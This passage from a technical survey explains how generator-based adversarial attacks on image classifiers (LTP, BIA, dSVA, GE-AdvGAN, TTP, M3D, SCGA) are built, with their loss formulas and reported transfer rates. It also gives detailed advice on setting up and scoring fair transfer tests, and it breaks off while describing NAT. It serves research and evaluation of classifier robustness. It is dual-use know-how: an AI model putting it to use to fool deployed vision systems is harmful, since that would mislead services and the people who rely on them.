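No class appears in the formula, so training needs no labels. Badly disturbing the features is meant to lead the later layers to a wrong answer, whatever those layers are. Nakka and Salzmann report that attacking the first layers takes large perturbations, and that attacking the last ones works well on the surrogate but transfers poorly. Trained on ImageNet, LTP had an average transfer rate of 86.8%, about 10 points above CDA's.

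Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond ImageNet Attack*, make a similar argument for their method, BIA, which minimizes the cosine similarity between the two sets of features:

$$\mathcal{L}_{BIA} = \frac{f_\ell(x) \cdot f_\ell(\hat{x})}{\|f_\ell(x)\| \, \|f_\ell(\hat{x})\|}.$$

BIA calls the features it attacks "low-level", but they come from layers well inside the network, such as the third of VGG-16's five pooling layers. The more important difference from LTP is that BIA uses cosine similarity, which ignores overall size, so its loss rewards only changes in the features' proportions. If a layer outputs 3 and 4 for the clean image and 6 and 8 for the altered one, LTP's loss counts this as a change of 25, but BIA's similarity is still 1, its maximum, because the proportions are the same.

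BIA's goal is to fool classifiers for tasks that the attacker knows nothing about, such as telling car models apart, after training only on ImageNet. Two optional additions are meant to help:

- Random normalization shifts and rescales the pixel values of both images by random amounts before the surrogate gets them. This imitates collections with different brightness and contrast. The spread of pixel values in ImageNet, for example, is about twice that in SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers.
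- An attention map averages all the feature maps of the chosen layer and gives more weight to positions where the average is strong. A single feature map may respond to the wrong part of an unfamiliar image, and averaging reduces the effect.

Zhang and colleagues report that their attack improves on earlier ones by an average of up to 7.71 points on coarse tasks and up to 25.91 points on fine-grained ones, such as identifying bird species.

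Feature losses don't always transfer better. Wu, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features*, compared CDA, which uses a loss on the final output, with BIA, which uses a feature loss, on several surrogates. With ResNet-152 as the surrogate, CDA fooled DenseNet-121 87.02% of the time and BIA 86.47%. With a vision transformer as the surrogate, CDA reached 90.10% and BIA only 33.77%. BIA's design comes from work on convolutional networks, and a badly chosen layer might explain part of the drop, but the account based on layers doesn't predict that CDA would transfer so much better.

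Wu and colleagues conclude that transformers need different features. Their method, dSVA, uses two transformers that learned from images without labels. DINO learned by comparing images as wholes, and its features mostly reflect overall shape. MAE learned by filling in hidden patches, and its features mostly reflect local texture. Inside each transformer, dSVA takes the numbers that decide how much the patches draw on one another, and weights them by a map $S$ of where the transformer's attention falls:

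$$\mathcal{L} = \cos\big(S \odot f_\ell(x),\; S \odot f_\ell(\hat{x})\big),$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries. The generator minimizes the average of this loss over the two transformers. ResNet-50's fooling rate was 57.59% with DINO alone, 78.07% with MAE alone and 81.70% with both. However, CDA trained against one ordinary transformer still did better on two of the transformer victims, Swin and PiT. *NAT* (2025) narrows the attack instead, and trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron.

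### Most of these losses do not reward realism

Like GAP and CDA, the methods LTP, BIA and dSVA have no discriminator that tests for realism, so only the pixel budget keeps the altered image close to the original. The training loss does not penalize changes within that budget, and changing a pixel by 10 will usually do more to fool the surrogate than changing it by 1.

Researchers often group these methods with GAN attacks. Gu and colleagues, for instance, list GAP, CDA and AdvGAN together as "unconditional generation". The grouping fits how the images are produced, but only AdvGAN has a trained discriminator, so a claim that GAP or CDA images look natural needs evidence from outside the training.

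### GE-AdvGAN edits the generator's gradients

GE-AdvGAN is an exception, because it keeps AdvGAN's discriminator and its limit on the overall size of the perturbation. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *GE-AdvGAN*, change only the gradient of the fooling loss, which tells the generator how each pixel affects that loss. They replace it with one averaged over several distorted copies:

1. Take the altered image $x + G(x)$ and make $N$ copies (10 in the main experiments), each with a little random noise.
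2. Convert each copy into frequencies with the discrete cosine transform, which describes an image as a sum of coarse and fine wave patterns. Multiply the strength of each pattern by a random number around 1, and convert the result back into an image $x_i$.
3. For each copy, compute how the pixels affect the surrogate's classification loss $L$. Average the results and keep only the signs:

$$g = -\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\partial L(x_i, y)}{\partial x_i}\Big).$$

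4. Pass $g$ back to the generator in place of the original gradient, along with the usual signals from the discriminator and the size limit.

The method uses frequencies because classifiers differ in which ones they are sensitive to, even when trained on the same images. A direction that raises the loss on all the copies is less likely to depend on one surrogate's sensitivities. The minus sign is needed because training lowers the generator's loss, while the attack has to raise the classifier's.

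For convenience, Zhu and colleagues also give a substitute loss, $-\frac{1}{B}\sum (x + G(x)) \cdot g$, where $B$ is the batch size, and describe it as equivalent. Its gradient is $-g/B$, which points the opposite way, so the loss as written would train the generator to help the classifier. Anyone who reimplements the method should check the sign of this loss.

GE-AdvGAN's reported gain over AdvGAN averages 46.3 points, but AdvGAN did badly in these tests even on its own surrogates. It fooled Inception-v3 on 54.7% of images and ResNet-152 on 34.3% when trained against each, while GE-AdvGAN reached 95.9% and 83.5%. Part of the gain therefore comes from fooling the surrogate more reliably, and the rest from better transfer.

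The discriminator doesn't seem to have kept the changes small. With a budget of 16, GE-AdvGAN changed pixels by an average of 13.8 to 14.0, more than 85% of the limit, compared with 15.0 to 15.3 for AdvGAN. Zhu and colleagues use this figure to assess "authenticity", but it measures only the size of the change.

Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with GE-AdvGAN+*, generalize the edit into a framework and try up to 12 kinds of gradient information in place of the frequency-based kind, including some from the surrogate's middle layers. Their best version gained another 5.9 points on average over GE-AdvGAN.

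### TTP matches the outputs of real images from the target class

Targeted attacks are harder than untargeted ones. In *On Generating Transferable Targeted Perturbations*, Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2021) argue that cross-entropy is a poor training loss for targeted attacks because it relies on the surrogate's class boundaries, which vary between classifiers.

Their method, TTP, uses real images of the target class as the model to imitate. Suppose the target is "fire truck". Cross-entropy is lowest when the surrogate gives all its probability to that class. But for a real photograph of a fire truck, the surrogate might give 90% to "fire truck" and most of the rest to "ambulance" and "tow truck". TTP trains the generator to reproduce outputs like these. If $P'$ is the surrogate's output for an altered image and $Q$ its output for a real image of the target class, the main loss is

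$$\mathcal{L} = D_{KL}(P' \| Q) + D_{KL}(Q \| P'), \qquad D_{KL}(P \| Q) = \sum_j P_j \log \frac{P_j}{Q_j}.$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they become more different. Its value depends on the order of the distributions, so TTP adds the values for both orders.

The loss has two more terms. The first repeats the matching on rotated, cropped, flipped or recoloured versions of the input photographs, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact position or colour. The second computes how similar the perturbed images in a batch are to one another, and trains the generator to reproduce the pattern of similarities found among real images of the target class.

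TTP depends on class boundaries more than its description suggests. When the surrogate is an ordinary ImageNet classifier, the "features" that TTP matches are the scores for the 1,000 classes, so the loss still works on the final layer, though it gives the generator a more realistic target output. TTP can also use a surrogate trained without labels, which produces no class scores.

With a VGG-19 surrogate and a perturbation budget of 16, TTP made a WideResNet classify 32.63% of images as the target class, about four times the rate of the best earlier generator. Each generator targets only one class, so an attacker has to train ten generators to target ten classes.

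### M3D trains against surrogates that disagree

Zhao, Chu and colleagues (2022), in *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks*, start from a bound on how often a targeted attack can fail. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of all classifiers that perform well on the task, and assume that the victim $h_b$ and the surrogate $h_s$ both belong to it. If $\mathcal{E}(h, t)$ measures how far classifier $h$ is from choosing the target on the altered images, then with high probability

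$$\mathcal{E}(h_b, t) \le \mathcal{E}(h_s, t) + \sup_{h, h' \in \mathcal{H}} \mathcal{E}(h, h') + \Omega.$$

The second term is the largest disagreement about the altered images between any two classifiers in the set, and $\Omega$ is a small correction. If the attack works on the surrogate and no two good classifiers disagree much about the images, the attack must also work on the victim. Earlier attacks reduced only the first term.

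M3D tries to reduce both. It uses two surrogates, $D_1$ and $D_2$, which start as pretrained classifiers and continue to learn during the attack. Training alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the surrogates fixed. Train the generator so that both choose the target class and their outputs on the altered images are as close as possible.
2. Hold the generator fixed. Train the surrogates to disagree as much as possible on the altered images, while still classifying clean images correctly.

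The second step searches for ways two good classifiers could disagree on the current images, and the first step removes them. This contest is much like the one in a GAN. Zhao and colleagues call $D_1$ and $D_2$ discriminators, although, like CDA's discriminators, they only classify.

The theory is better as motivation than as a guarantee, because the bound depends on the maximum disagreement between any two good classifiers, while M3D measures the disagreement between two networks of the same architecture. That maximum could be much larger than what M3D measures, and no one has computed it.

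The method's own ablation is more convincing because its three versions differ only in how they use the surrogates. All three start from ResNet-50, and each figure is the share of images that a victim classifier assigned to the target class.

| Surrogates | VGG-19 | DenseNet-121 | ResNet-152 | ResNet-50 trained on stylized images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed | 71.26% | 81.73% | 78.36% | 24.18% |
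| Two, still learning | 76.86% | 85.07% | 79.51% | 31.48% |
| Two, trained to disagree | 92.41% | 94.39% | 93.85% | 65.36% |

A second surrogate helps a little, and the disagreement helps much more. The largest gain is on the last victim, which was trained on images with altered textures so that it would rely more on shape. Zhao and colleagues also found that TTP and M3D moved images out of their original class about equally well, but M3D was better at getting them into the target class.

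Newer targeted generators vary these ideas. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) pulls the features of every altered image towards those of a chosen anchor and limits the size of the perturbation with a separate loss. *Towards Cross-Domain Multi-Targeted Adversarial Attacks* (2025) describes a generator that takes its target from example images. Training the whole network on the combined loss failed because the part meant to extract features from the examples didn't learn to do so. The fix was to let one of the two losses update only the later parts of the generator.

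### SCGA stabilizes the generator's early features

Jeong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Black-Box Generative Attacks via Generator Semantic Consistency*, focus on the generator's internal features, whereas all the methods so far change the signal that comes from the surrogate. The usual generator shrinks the image, passes it through six processing blocks and enlarges it again. The outline of the main object is clear in the early blocks and blurs in later ones. To measure this, they split each block's features into two clusters, foreground and background, and compute the overlap with a correct outline of the object. For CDA's generator, the overlap falls from 37.72% in the early blocks to 32.14% in the late ones. Attacks that transfer better tend to have a steadier overlap across blocks.

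Their method, SCGA, keeps a second copy of the generator, the teacher. Its weights $\theta'$ are a running average of the trained generator's weights $\theta$:

$$\theta' \leftarrow \eta\, \theta' + (1 - \eta)\, \theta.$$

Averaging smooths out the fluctuations of individual training steps. An added loss penalizes the generator when the cosine similarity between its early features and the teacher's drops below a threshold $\tau$:

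$$\mathcal{L}_{cons} = \sum_{\ell \in early} w_\ell \, \max\big(0,\; \tau - \cos(g_\ell, g'_\ell)\big),$$

where $g_\ell$ and $g'_\ell$ are the features of the generator and the teacher at block $\ell$, and $w_\ell$ is a learned weight. The full loss adds this term to BIA's. After training, the attacker uses the teacher to make the images, so the attack takes no longer than before.

The formula only keeps the generator close to its own recent average and contains no information about objects. Jeong and colleagues expect object outlines to survive because the average is less noisy. They tested this on six existing attacks by measuring how much the overlap varied between blocks. The variation fell for five of them (from 2.82 to 2.06 for BIA) but rose from 2.59 to 2.98 for LTP. Steadier outlines inside the generator don't make the final image look more natural, since the perturbation can still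 use the whole pixel budget.

Jeong and colleagues report consistent improvements in transfer across architectures, types of image and tasks, but some are small. On segmentation, where the victim labels every pixel, the baseline attack cut the average score of two victims from 74.05 to 24.75, and SCGA lowered it by another 1.35 points. On object detection, the baseline cut the score from 61.69 to 24.72, and SCGA lowered it by another 0.20.

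## How to set up and score a transfer test

The transfer rates quoted so far come from tests with different victims, images and budgets, and any of these can change a score as much as a new training loss does. A transfer test has seven steps: choosing the surrogate, choosing the victims, choosing the images, setting the perturbation budget, saving the altered images as files, having the victims classify them, and counting the errors. Several common mistakes in these steps raise the score without improving the attack.

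### Surrogate and victims

The first step is to fix the surrogate and measure how often the attack fools it. If that rate is low, a poor transfer score may mean only that the attack is weak. For this reason, AdvGAN's low transfer scores in GE-AdvGAN's tests are hard to interpret.

The victims should not all resemble the surrogate, because resemblance helps the attacker. Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) measured this effect in *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* They trained 60 detectors to label pictures of faces as real or manipulated, combining six architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training images. They compared pairs of detectors that shared a property with otherwise matching pairs that didn't. Under one attack, the success rate was 22.34 points higher when surrogate and victim had the same architecture. Under another, the largest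 effects came from shared pretraining (21.25 points) and shared training images (19.03 points). These detectors choose between only two labels, so the exact figures won't carry over to ImageNet classifiers.

A good test therefore includes both convolutional networks and transformers. In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) attacked five convolutional networks, four transformers and MLP-Mixer, which belongs to neither family. They report that testing only on older convolutional networks, as many papers had done, would have led them to different conclusions about which attacks work best. *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) suggests measuring the similarity between networks instead of guessing it from the names of their architectures. It uses centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares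 how two networks represent the same images. It advises organizations testing their own classifier to use more than two surrogates, including at least one very similar to the classifier and at least one dissimilar.

In most ImageNet tests, the surrogate and the victim were trained on the same photographs, so they have something in common even when their architectures differ. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that an attacker who has the victim's training data, or even knows its number of classes, isn't really facing a black box. They find that this knowledge inflates transfer scores. A test between two ImageNet classifiers is therefore good evidence about transfer between architectures, but weaker evidence about transfer to a commercial classifier with private training data.

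Testing on outdated weights may also overstate how well an attack would work on a classifier deployed today. The torchvision library now offers ResNet weights trained with stronger data augmentation, which Wang and colleagues note are harder to fool. They recommend the library's "DEFAULT" setting. Since the default can change between versions, a paper should also name the exact weights.

### Images

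A photograph that the victim already mislabels can't show whether the attack works, so many tests use only photographs that several classifiers label correctly. Li and colleagues selected 5,000 ImageNet photographs that all ten of their victims classified correctly. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; not the group behind M3D) used 5,000 that four convolutional networks classified correctly, about five from each class.

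This filter removes the difficult photographs. In *Selection of Source Images Heavily Influences the Effectiveness of Adversarial Attacks*, Ozbulak, Anzaku and colleagues (2021) kept only the photographs that seven classifiers all labelled correctly, which left 19,025 of the 50,000 in the validation set. Photographs that every classifier labels correctly are probably harder to attack, so a filtered set may give lower scores than a random one. In *Measuring the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Petrov and Hospedales (2019) used a stricter filter so that random changes would rarely fool the classifiers. They kept about 500 images that all five of their classifiers labelled correctly with at least 0.98 confidence.

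Even after filtering, Ozbulak and colleagues found that transfer success could differ by up to 12.5% between random sets of 1,000 photographs. A comparison of two attacks should therefore use the same photographs for both, and the paper should publish the file names. The test set should also exclude any photographs used to train the generator.

### Budget

Unless every attack has the same limit on how much it can change an image, one attack can score higher just by changing the images more. Petrov and Hospedales ran several attacks on one sample image and measured how much each had changed the image when it first fooled the classifier. The largest change, in mean squared error, was about 12,000 times the smallest. For their main tests, they ran every attack without a limit, then clipped the results to the same set of limits, from 0 to 150 in steps of 5. This gives a curve of success rates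 for each attack, which is more informative than a single point. However, clipping afterwards puts some attacks at a disadvantage, because they might have found a better perturbation if the limit had applied from the start.

A generator's training budget can differ from its test budget. Zhao and colleagues trained GAP generators with budgets from 4 to 32 and tested them all at 16. The training budget alone changed the transfer rate by about 25 points. Training budgets between 8 and 16 worked best whatever the test budget was. If two papers both report results at 16 but their generators were trained at 4 and 10, comparing their losses isn't fair.

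### Saving and classifying

Attacks compute pixel values with decimals, but an ordinary image file stores whole numbers from 0 to 255. If an attack raises a pixel from 120 to 120.4, saving the image rounds it back to 120. *Taking Care of The Discretization Problem* (2019) calls this gap between computed and valid images the discretization problem. A test that passes the decimals straight to the victim measures an attack that nobody could carry out with a normal image.

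How much this matters depends on the size of the perturbation. *Walking on the Edge* (2019) reports almost no difference when the changes are large. When they are small, the altered image often lies just across the classifier's boundary, and rounding can push it back to the correct side. At a budget of 16, rounding should rarely decide the outcome, since it moves a pixel value by at most 0.5. However, *DMS* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reports that attacks perform markedly worse after the images are saved. The conversion method may contribute, because some software drops the decimals instead of rounding, which never raises a value and can lower it by almost 1.

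Wang and colleagues recommend saving the images as PNG or JPG before the test. PNG compression is lossless, so it is better for measuring the attack itself. JPG compression discards some detail, which can weaken the perturbation and push pixel values past the budget. JPG makes sense if the images would have to pass through a service that compresses them. With either format, the simplest way to check the budget is to reload the saved files and compute the largest change from the originals.

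Each image should then go through the victim model's usual preprocessing. For a ResNet-50, Li and colleagues resize the image to 256 by 256 pixels and crop the central 224 by 224. Skipping such steps lowered the victims' average accuracy under a simple attack from 87.79% to 86.16%, which made the attack look slightly stronger than it was. Zhao and colleagues leave these steps out and test input processing separately, as a defence. That is also reasonable, but scores from the two set-ups aren't directly comparable.

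### Counting the errors

Let $x_i$ be an original image, $x'_i$ its altered version, $y_i$ the correct label and $f$ the victim. Papers commonly use one of two success rates. The all-images rate is

$$R_{all} = \frac{\text{number of images with } f(x'_i) \neq y_i}{\text{number of images}}.$$

The initially-correct rate leaves out images that the victim mislabelled before the attack:

$$R_{correct} = \frac{\text{number of images with } f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(x'_i) \neq y_i}{\text{number of images with } f(x_i) = y_i}.$$

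Suppose a victim gets 800 of 1,000 images right. After the attack it gets 600 wrong, including 180 that it already had wrong.

| | Wrong after the attack | Right after the attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right before | 420 | 380 | 800 |
| Wrong before | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The all-images rate is 600/1,000, or 60%, and the initially-correct rate is 420/800, or 52.5%. An attack that changed nothing would score 20% on the all-images rate and 0% on the initially-correct rate.

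Wang and colleagues define success with the all-images rate, as does *PAR-AdvGAN* (2025), a variant of AdvGAN. Mamede and colleagues use the initially-correct rate, because it separates the errors the attack causes from those the victim makes anyway. The two rates are equal if every victim classifies all the original images correctly.

For defended classifiers, an attack's success rate can differ a lot from the increase in errors it caused, because these classifiers often make more mistakes on ordinary images. One adversarially trained classifier in Zhao and colleagues' tests was right on 77.8% of the unaltered images, so it was already wrong on 22.2%. PGD's "success rate" against it was 22.1%, which means the attack did not increase the classifier's errors.

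If a paper gives only the all-images rate and the victim's error rate $e$ on unaltered images, a reader can still work out a minimum for the initially-correct rate:

$$R_{correct} \geq \frac{R_{all} - e}{1 - e}.$$

In the example this is (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 50%, close to the true 52.5%. The estimate is good whenever the classifier still misclassifies most of the images it got wrong before the attack.

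Some papers, including the CDA paper, instead count every image whose label changes, even if the original label was wrong. In the example, this count would include the 420 images that became wrong, the 20 that became right, and any of the 180 images that stayed wrong but changed label. The rate could be anywhere from 44% to 62%.

*Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025) counts only images that both classifiers originally got right and that fool the surrogate after the attack, and reports the share of these that also fool the victim. This separates transfer from the attack's strength on the surrogate, but it can give a weak attack a high score. If an attack fools the surrogate on only 10 images out of 1,000 and the victim on 9 of those, it scores 90%. The score therefore has to be reported alongside the attack's success rate on the surrogate.

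Li and colleagues avoid the choice by reporting the victim's accuracy on the altered images; lower accuracy is better for the attacker. This makes it easier to add victims later, because a new victim may not classify all the original images correctly.

### A control with random noise

Some images are so close to a classifier's boundary that almost any change will alter their predicted label. Ozbulak and colleagues applied random noise and contrast changes to 19,025 photographs that seven classifiers had all labelled correctly. With a budget of 38, about half of the photographs changed label for at least one classifier. This figure combines several distortions and seven classifiers, so the rate for a single victim and one kind of noise would be lower. Even so, an attack can get credit for errors that have little to do with its design.

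The control is easy to run. The tester moves every pixel value in each original image up or down by the full budget, choosing the direction at random, then saves and classifies the noisy images in the same way as the adversarial ones. The report should give both rates. Suppose noise fools the victim in the example on 40 of the 800 images it had classified correctly, or 5%. Almost all of the attack's 52.5% would then come from the particular pattern of its perturbation. If noise fooled the victim on 240 of them (30%), someone without a surrogate could achieve more than half of the attack's score.

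An image that a GAN creates from random numbers has no original to add noise to, so a suitable control is a set of ordinary images from the same GAN, generated without searching for adversarial ones or retraining the GAN to produce them. If the victim mislabels many of these, its errors on the adversarial images may occur because it handles generated images badly.

### A 95% interval

A success rate from 1,000 images is an estimate of the rate for the whole collection they come from. For a rate $p$ on $n$ images, an approximate 95% interval is

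$$p \pm 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The all-images rate of 60% therefore has an interval from 57.0% to 63.0%. The initially-correct rate of 52.5% comes from only 800 images, and its interval is wider, from 49.0% to 56.0%. (The 12.5% gap that Ozbulak and colleagues found between sets of 1,000 is an extreme case. Most pairs of random sets should be much closer than that.)

Smaller samples are common when each query costs money. Zhao and colleagues tested 100 images per attack on Google Cloud Vision, a commercial service. PGD scored 55% and a newer attack scored 65%, each with a margin of error of nearly 10 points either way. The difference could easily be due to chance.

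The formula fails when the success rate is near 0% or 100%. If a targeted attack succeeds on none of 1,000 images, the formula gives an interval of zero width, as if the true rate were certainly zero. Wilson's interval, a standard alternative, runs from 0% to about 0.4%.

When two attacks alter the same photographs, comparing their separate intervals wastes information. Suppose attack A fools the victim on 600 of 1,000 images and attack B on 570. Their intervals overlap, from 57.0% to 63.0% and from 53.9% to 60.1%. But suppose that most of the images fool the victim under both attacks or neither, and that only A succeeds on 50 and only B on 20. With $b = 50$ and $c = 20$, the interval for the difference is

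$$\frac{b - c}{n} \pm \frac{1.96}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}},$$

or 1.4 to 4.6 points. A's lead is small, but it is unlikely to be an accident of which images the researchers drew.

These intervals cover only the choice of images. Retraining a generator from a different random start will also change its score, and the only way to measure by how much is to train several. Zhao and colleagues repeated their tests five times on 1,000 images and found standard deviations of at most 1.3 points. But 16 of the 23 attacks, including all five generators, got the same score every time. This suggests that the repeats reused the trained generators, so the small deviations don't show how much a generator's score depends on its training run.

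The choice of victims also adds uncertainty. Mamede and colleagues estimated this uncertainty by leaving out each detector in turn, both as surrogate and as victim, and recalculating the result. With only a few victims, reporting each score separately is better than relying on the average.

### Best of several attempts, and tuning on the victims

An attacker who can try many images is more likely to succeed than one who can try only one. If ten independent attempts each have a 10% chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 65%. If a paper makes ten versions of each image and counts a success when any of them works, its success rate measures something different from that of a single-attempt attack.

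For their deepfake detectors, Mamede and colleagues report an average success rate over individual surrogates of 7.21% for one attack and 19.52% for the other. When they chose the most successful surrogate and attack separately for each image, the rate rose to 64.48%, even though they excluded surrogates with the victim's architecture or its full set of training images. Under the paper's rules, they were choosing from 60 to 80 altered versions of each image. They present 64.48% as an upper bound on the risk to the victim, which is fair, but comparing it with another attack's single-attempt rate would be a mistake. An attacker without feedback from the victim also couldn't know which version to send.

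Tuning on the victims is a related fault, because a transfer attack may not use the victims' outputs. Researchers can break this rule without noticing, for example by saving a generator at 20 points during training, testing each version on the victims, and publishing the best one. Even if all 20 versions had a true success rate of 60%, the best would score about 63% on 1,000 images by luck, assuming independent errors. The larger risk is that the choice favours these particular victims, as when researchers pick the surrogate layer to disrupt by checking which one transfers best to them. The published score would then be higher than the attack's success rate on other classifiers.

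The remedy is to keep some images and some victim classifiers out of the tuning. Li and colleagues tuned each attack on 500 separate images, using the ten classifiers in their main test, and then attacked 15 further classifiers. Their conclusions held, except that a different attack performed best. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) describes an attack that did much worse on held-out classifiers. Its success rates were 87.36% and 83.73% on two adversarially trained classifiers that its designers had not held out, and 62.76% and 58.11% on two that they had. Part of the gap may be because the held-out classifiers were already harder to fool.

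### Targeted attacks

A targeted test should leave out images that already belong to the target class, because the victim would probably give them the target label without any attack. The control is the share of unaltered or noisy images that get the target label. With 1,000 classes, a random guess would match the target 0.1% of the time, but some labels come up far more often. Zhao and colleagues found that victims labelled almost all of CDA's untargeted images "harp". An attack targeting "harp" could therefore score well even if it couldn't reach other classes. Results should cover several targets, with a separate score for each target when each generator serves only one.

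Papers may also report top-5 scores, which use the five classes with the highest probabilities. A targeted attack succeeds by this score if the target is among the five, which is easier than making it the top class. An untargeted attack succeeds if the correct class is no longer among the five, which is harder than removing it from first place. Suppose a victim's five highest classes for an altered goldfish image are "tench", "goldfish", "coral reef", "school bus" and "harp". An untargeted attack has succeeded by the top-1 score but failed by the top-5 score, while the opposite is true of a targeted attack aiming for "school bus".

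Top-5 scoring is useful for untargeted attacks because it filters out some near misses. Under top-1 scoring, turning a "tabby" into a "tiger cat" counts as much as turning it into a "school bus". *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021) points out that many studies never check which wrong classes their images end up in. A list of the most frequent wrong labels would reveal near misses and show whether a single label dominates.

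### Fair comparisons between attacks

Zhao and colleagues sort 23 attacks into five categories. Four contain attacks that optimize each image separately, grouped by whether they modify the gradient, the input, the loss or the surrogate. The fifth contains generator-based attacks. Like Wang and colleagues, they recommend comparing a new attack with others in its own category, where the usual question is whether it should replace an older method.

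Papers often leave this question unanswered. *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier version of the same study, describes how a paper may combine its new attack A with an older attack B, then compare the combination with B alone. If the combination does better, A adds something to B, but A may still be the worse attack. By the study's count, the original papers for 13 of the 23 attacks made no direct comparison within the category, although the earliest attacks had few rivals.

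The attacks' settings also have to match. Two of the attacks, DI and VT, average the surrogate's gradients over randomly altered copies of the image. DI resizes and pads the copies, while VT adds noise to them. With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ResNet-50 as the victim and 20 copies each, DI scored 76.46% and VT 68.62%. The newer VT seemed better when DI used only one copy and scored 65.38%. Li and colleagues similarly found that simple baselines beat VT and two other attacks when given as much computation. This suggests that the gains came mostly from averaging over altered copies and less from the ideas that the original papers credited.

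The number of optimization steps can bias a comparison in the same way. Zhao and colleagues found that attacks that stabilize the gradient converge within 10 steps and may get worse after that, while they needed 50 steps to be sure that the other image-by-image attacks had converged. They recommend plotting the success rate against the number of steps instead of using the same number of steps for every attack. Targeted attacks need even more steps. Wang and colleagues use 300 for them and 10 for untargeted attacks. A targeted generator will look better than it is if it is compared with an image-by-image attack that was stopped after 10 steps.

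A fair test of two training losses for a generator uses the same surrogate, generator architecture and training images for both, and the same amount of training, enough for both to stop improving. Wang and colleagues also ask for the amount of computation used, since many recent attacks score higher by using more of it. Training a generator takes a lot of computation but each image after that takes almost none, so the average per image falls as the attacker makes more images. Finding the strongest threat to a classifier still requires comparing attacks across categories. Zhao and colleagues do this only after finding good settings for each category, so that no attack loses just because its settings were poor.

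## What transfer tests find on convolutional, transformer and defended classifiers

Wang and colleagues tested more than 100 attacks against the same thirteen victims (eight undefended classifiers and five with defences), using 1,000 ImageNet-style photographs and a budget of 16/255. The table gives success rates, in per cent, for a few of these attacks on the undefended victims. The rates cover all the photographs, including any that a victim would have mislabelled without an attack.

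| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | MobileNet-v2 | Inception-v3 | Visformer | Swin | PiT | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDA | 97.1 | 99.2 | 98.4 | 95.9 | 91.6 | 68.7 | 44.6 | 38.3 |
| LTP | 99.6 | 99.8 | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.4 | 94.1 | 69.7 | 53.5 |
| GE-AdvGAN | 68.1 | 90.1 | 90.3 | 79.8 | 37.8 | 27.0 | 12.1 | 18.1 |
| dSVA | 68.0 | 90.3 | 90.5 | 89.3 | 66.1 | 53.1 | 36.5 | 56.3 |
| DiffAttack | 92.3 | 51.3 | 51.3 | 47.1 | 44.5 | 47.1 | 44.3 | 30.7 |
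| I-FGSM | 99.6 | 36.5 | 33.6 | 17.7 | 14.4 | 15.7 | 11.7 | 7.5 |
| OPS | 99.8 | 98.8 | 98.6 | 98.7 | 97.1 | 96.3 | 95.3 | 90.6 |

The first four rows are generators that alter a photograph in one pass. (The benchmark calls CDA "CDTP".) DiffAttack works on one photograph at a time and changes its internal representation in a diffusion model, a network that makes images by removing noise step by step. The last two rows, I-FGSM and OPS, are included for comparison. They are iterative attacks, which optimize each image separately, and both use ResNet-50 as the surrogate, so their first column is a white-box score. I-FGSM repeats FGSM in small steps. OPS averages over many random variations while it optimizes, and it has the highest average score in the benchmark.

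### Strong on convolutional networks, uneven on transformers

CDA and LTP fool all four convolutional networks more than 95% of the time. Their success rates on the four transformers vary much more, but both fool Visformer most often, followed by Swin, PiT and ViT. That order roughly follows how much each design resembles a convolutional network. Visformer combines convolutions with attention, and Swin computes attention within small windows of the image, while every patch in a ViT can attend to every other patch from the first layer. The pattern is only suggestive, because the tests include just one model of each design.

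GE-AdvGAN is the only attack in the table with a discriminator that tests for realism, so it is the most relevant to claims about GANs. It averages 82% on the convolutional networks and 24% on the transformers, the lowest transformer average of the seven attacks in its category. Its 12.1% on PiT is barely above I-FGSM's 11.7%, and PiT would have made some of those errors on the original photographs. These results are good evidence that GE-AdvGAN's images fool unseen convolutional networks, but very little evidence that they fool PiT.

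### The surrogates behind these scores

Wang and colleagues use ResNet-50 as the surrogate unless they say otherwise, but they don't name a surrogate for their generator results, and the scores suggest that the surrogate varied.

- DiffAttack almost certainly used ResNet-50. It scores 92.3% there and around 50% or less elsewhere. Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Transfer Attack*, ran DiffAttack with a ResNet-50 surrogate and got nearly the same numbers, including 92.7% on ResNet-50 and 47.0% on Inception-v3.
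- dSVA trains against two self-supervised transformers, DINO and MAE, so all eight of its scores should be transfer scores.
- GE-AdvGAN does worse on ResNet-50 than on the other three convolutional networks. That points to another surrogate, though a weak generator can do worse on its own surrogate than on an easier victim.
- CDA and LTP are too close to 100% to tell. LTP's scores on VGG-16 and ResNet-50 differ by two images.

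The choice of surrogate can matter more than the choice of attack. When Shaar and colleagues tested P2FA, an iterative attack, it fooled a ViT 57.7% of the time with ResNet-152 as the surrogate, 39.4% with ResNet-50 and 15.2% with VGG-16. LTP's 53.5% on ViT might therefore be due largely to its loss or largely to a well-chosen surrogate. The table gives a fair idea of what these generators can do, but it is a poor basis for deciding which training loss is best.

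### NAT's test on 41 architectures

A better controlled comparison comes from *NAT*, which uses one surrogate (VGG-16), one budget (10) and 5,000 photographs for all its ImageNet results. NAT trains each generator to disrupt one neuron, meaning one of the 512 channels in a middle layer of VGG-16. Training 512 generators in full would cost too much, so the method goes in stages:

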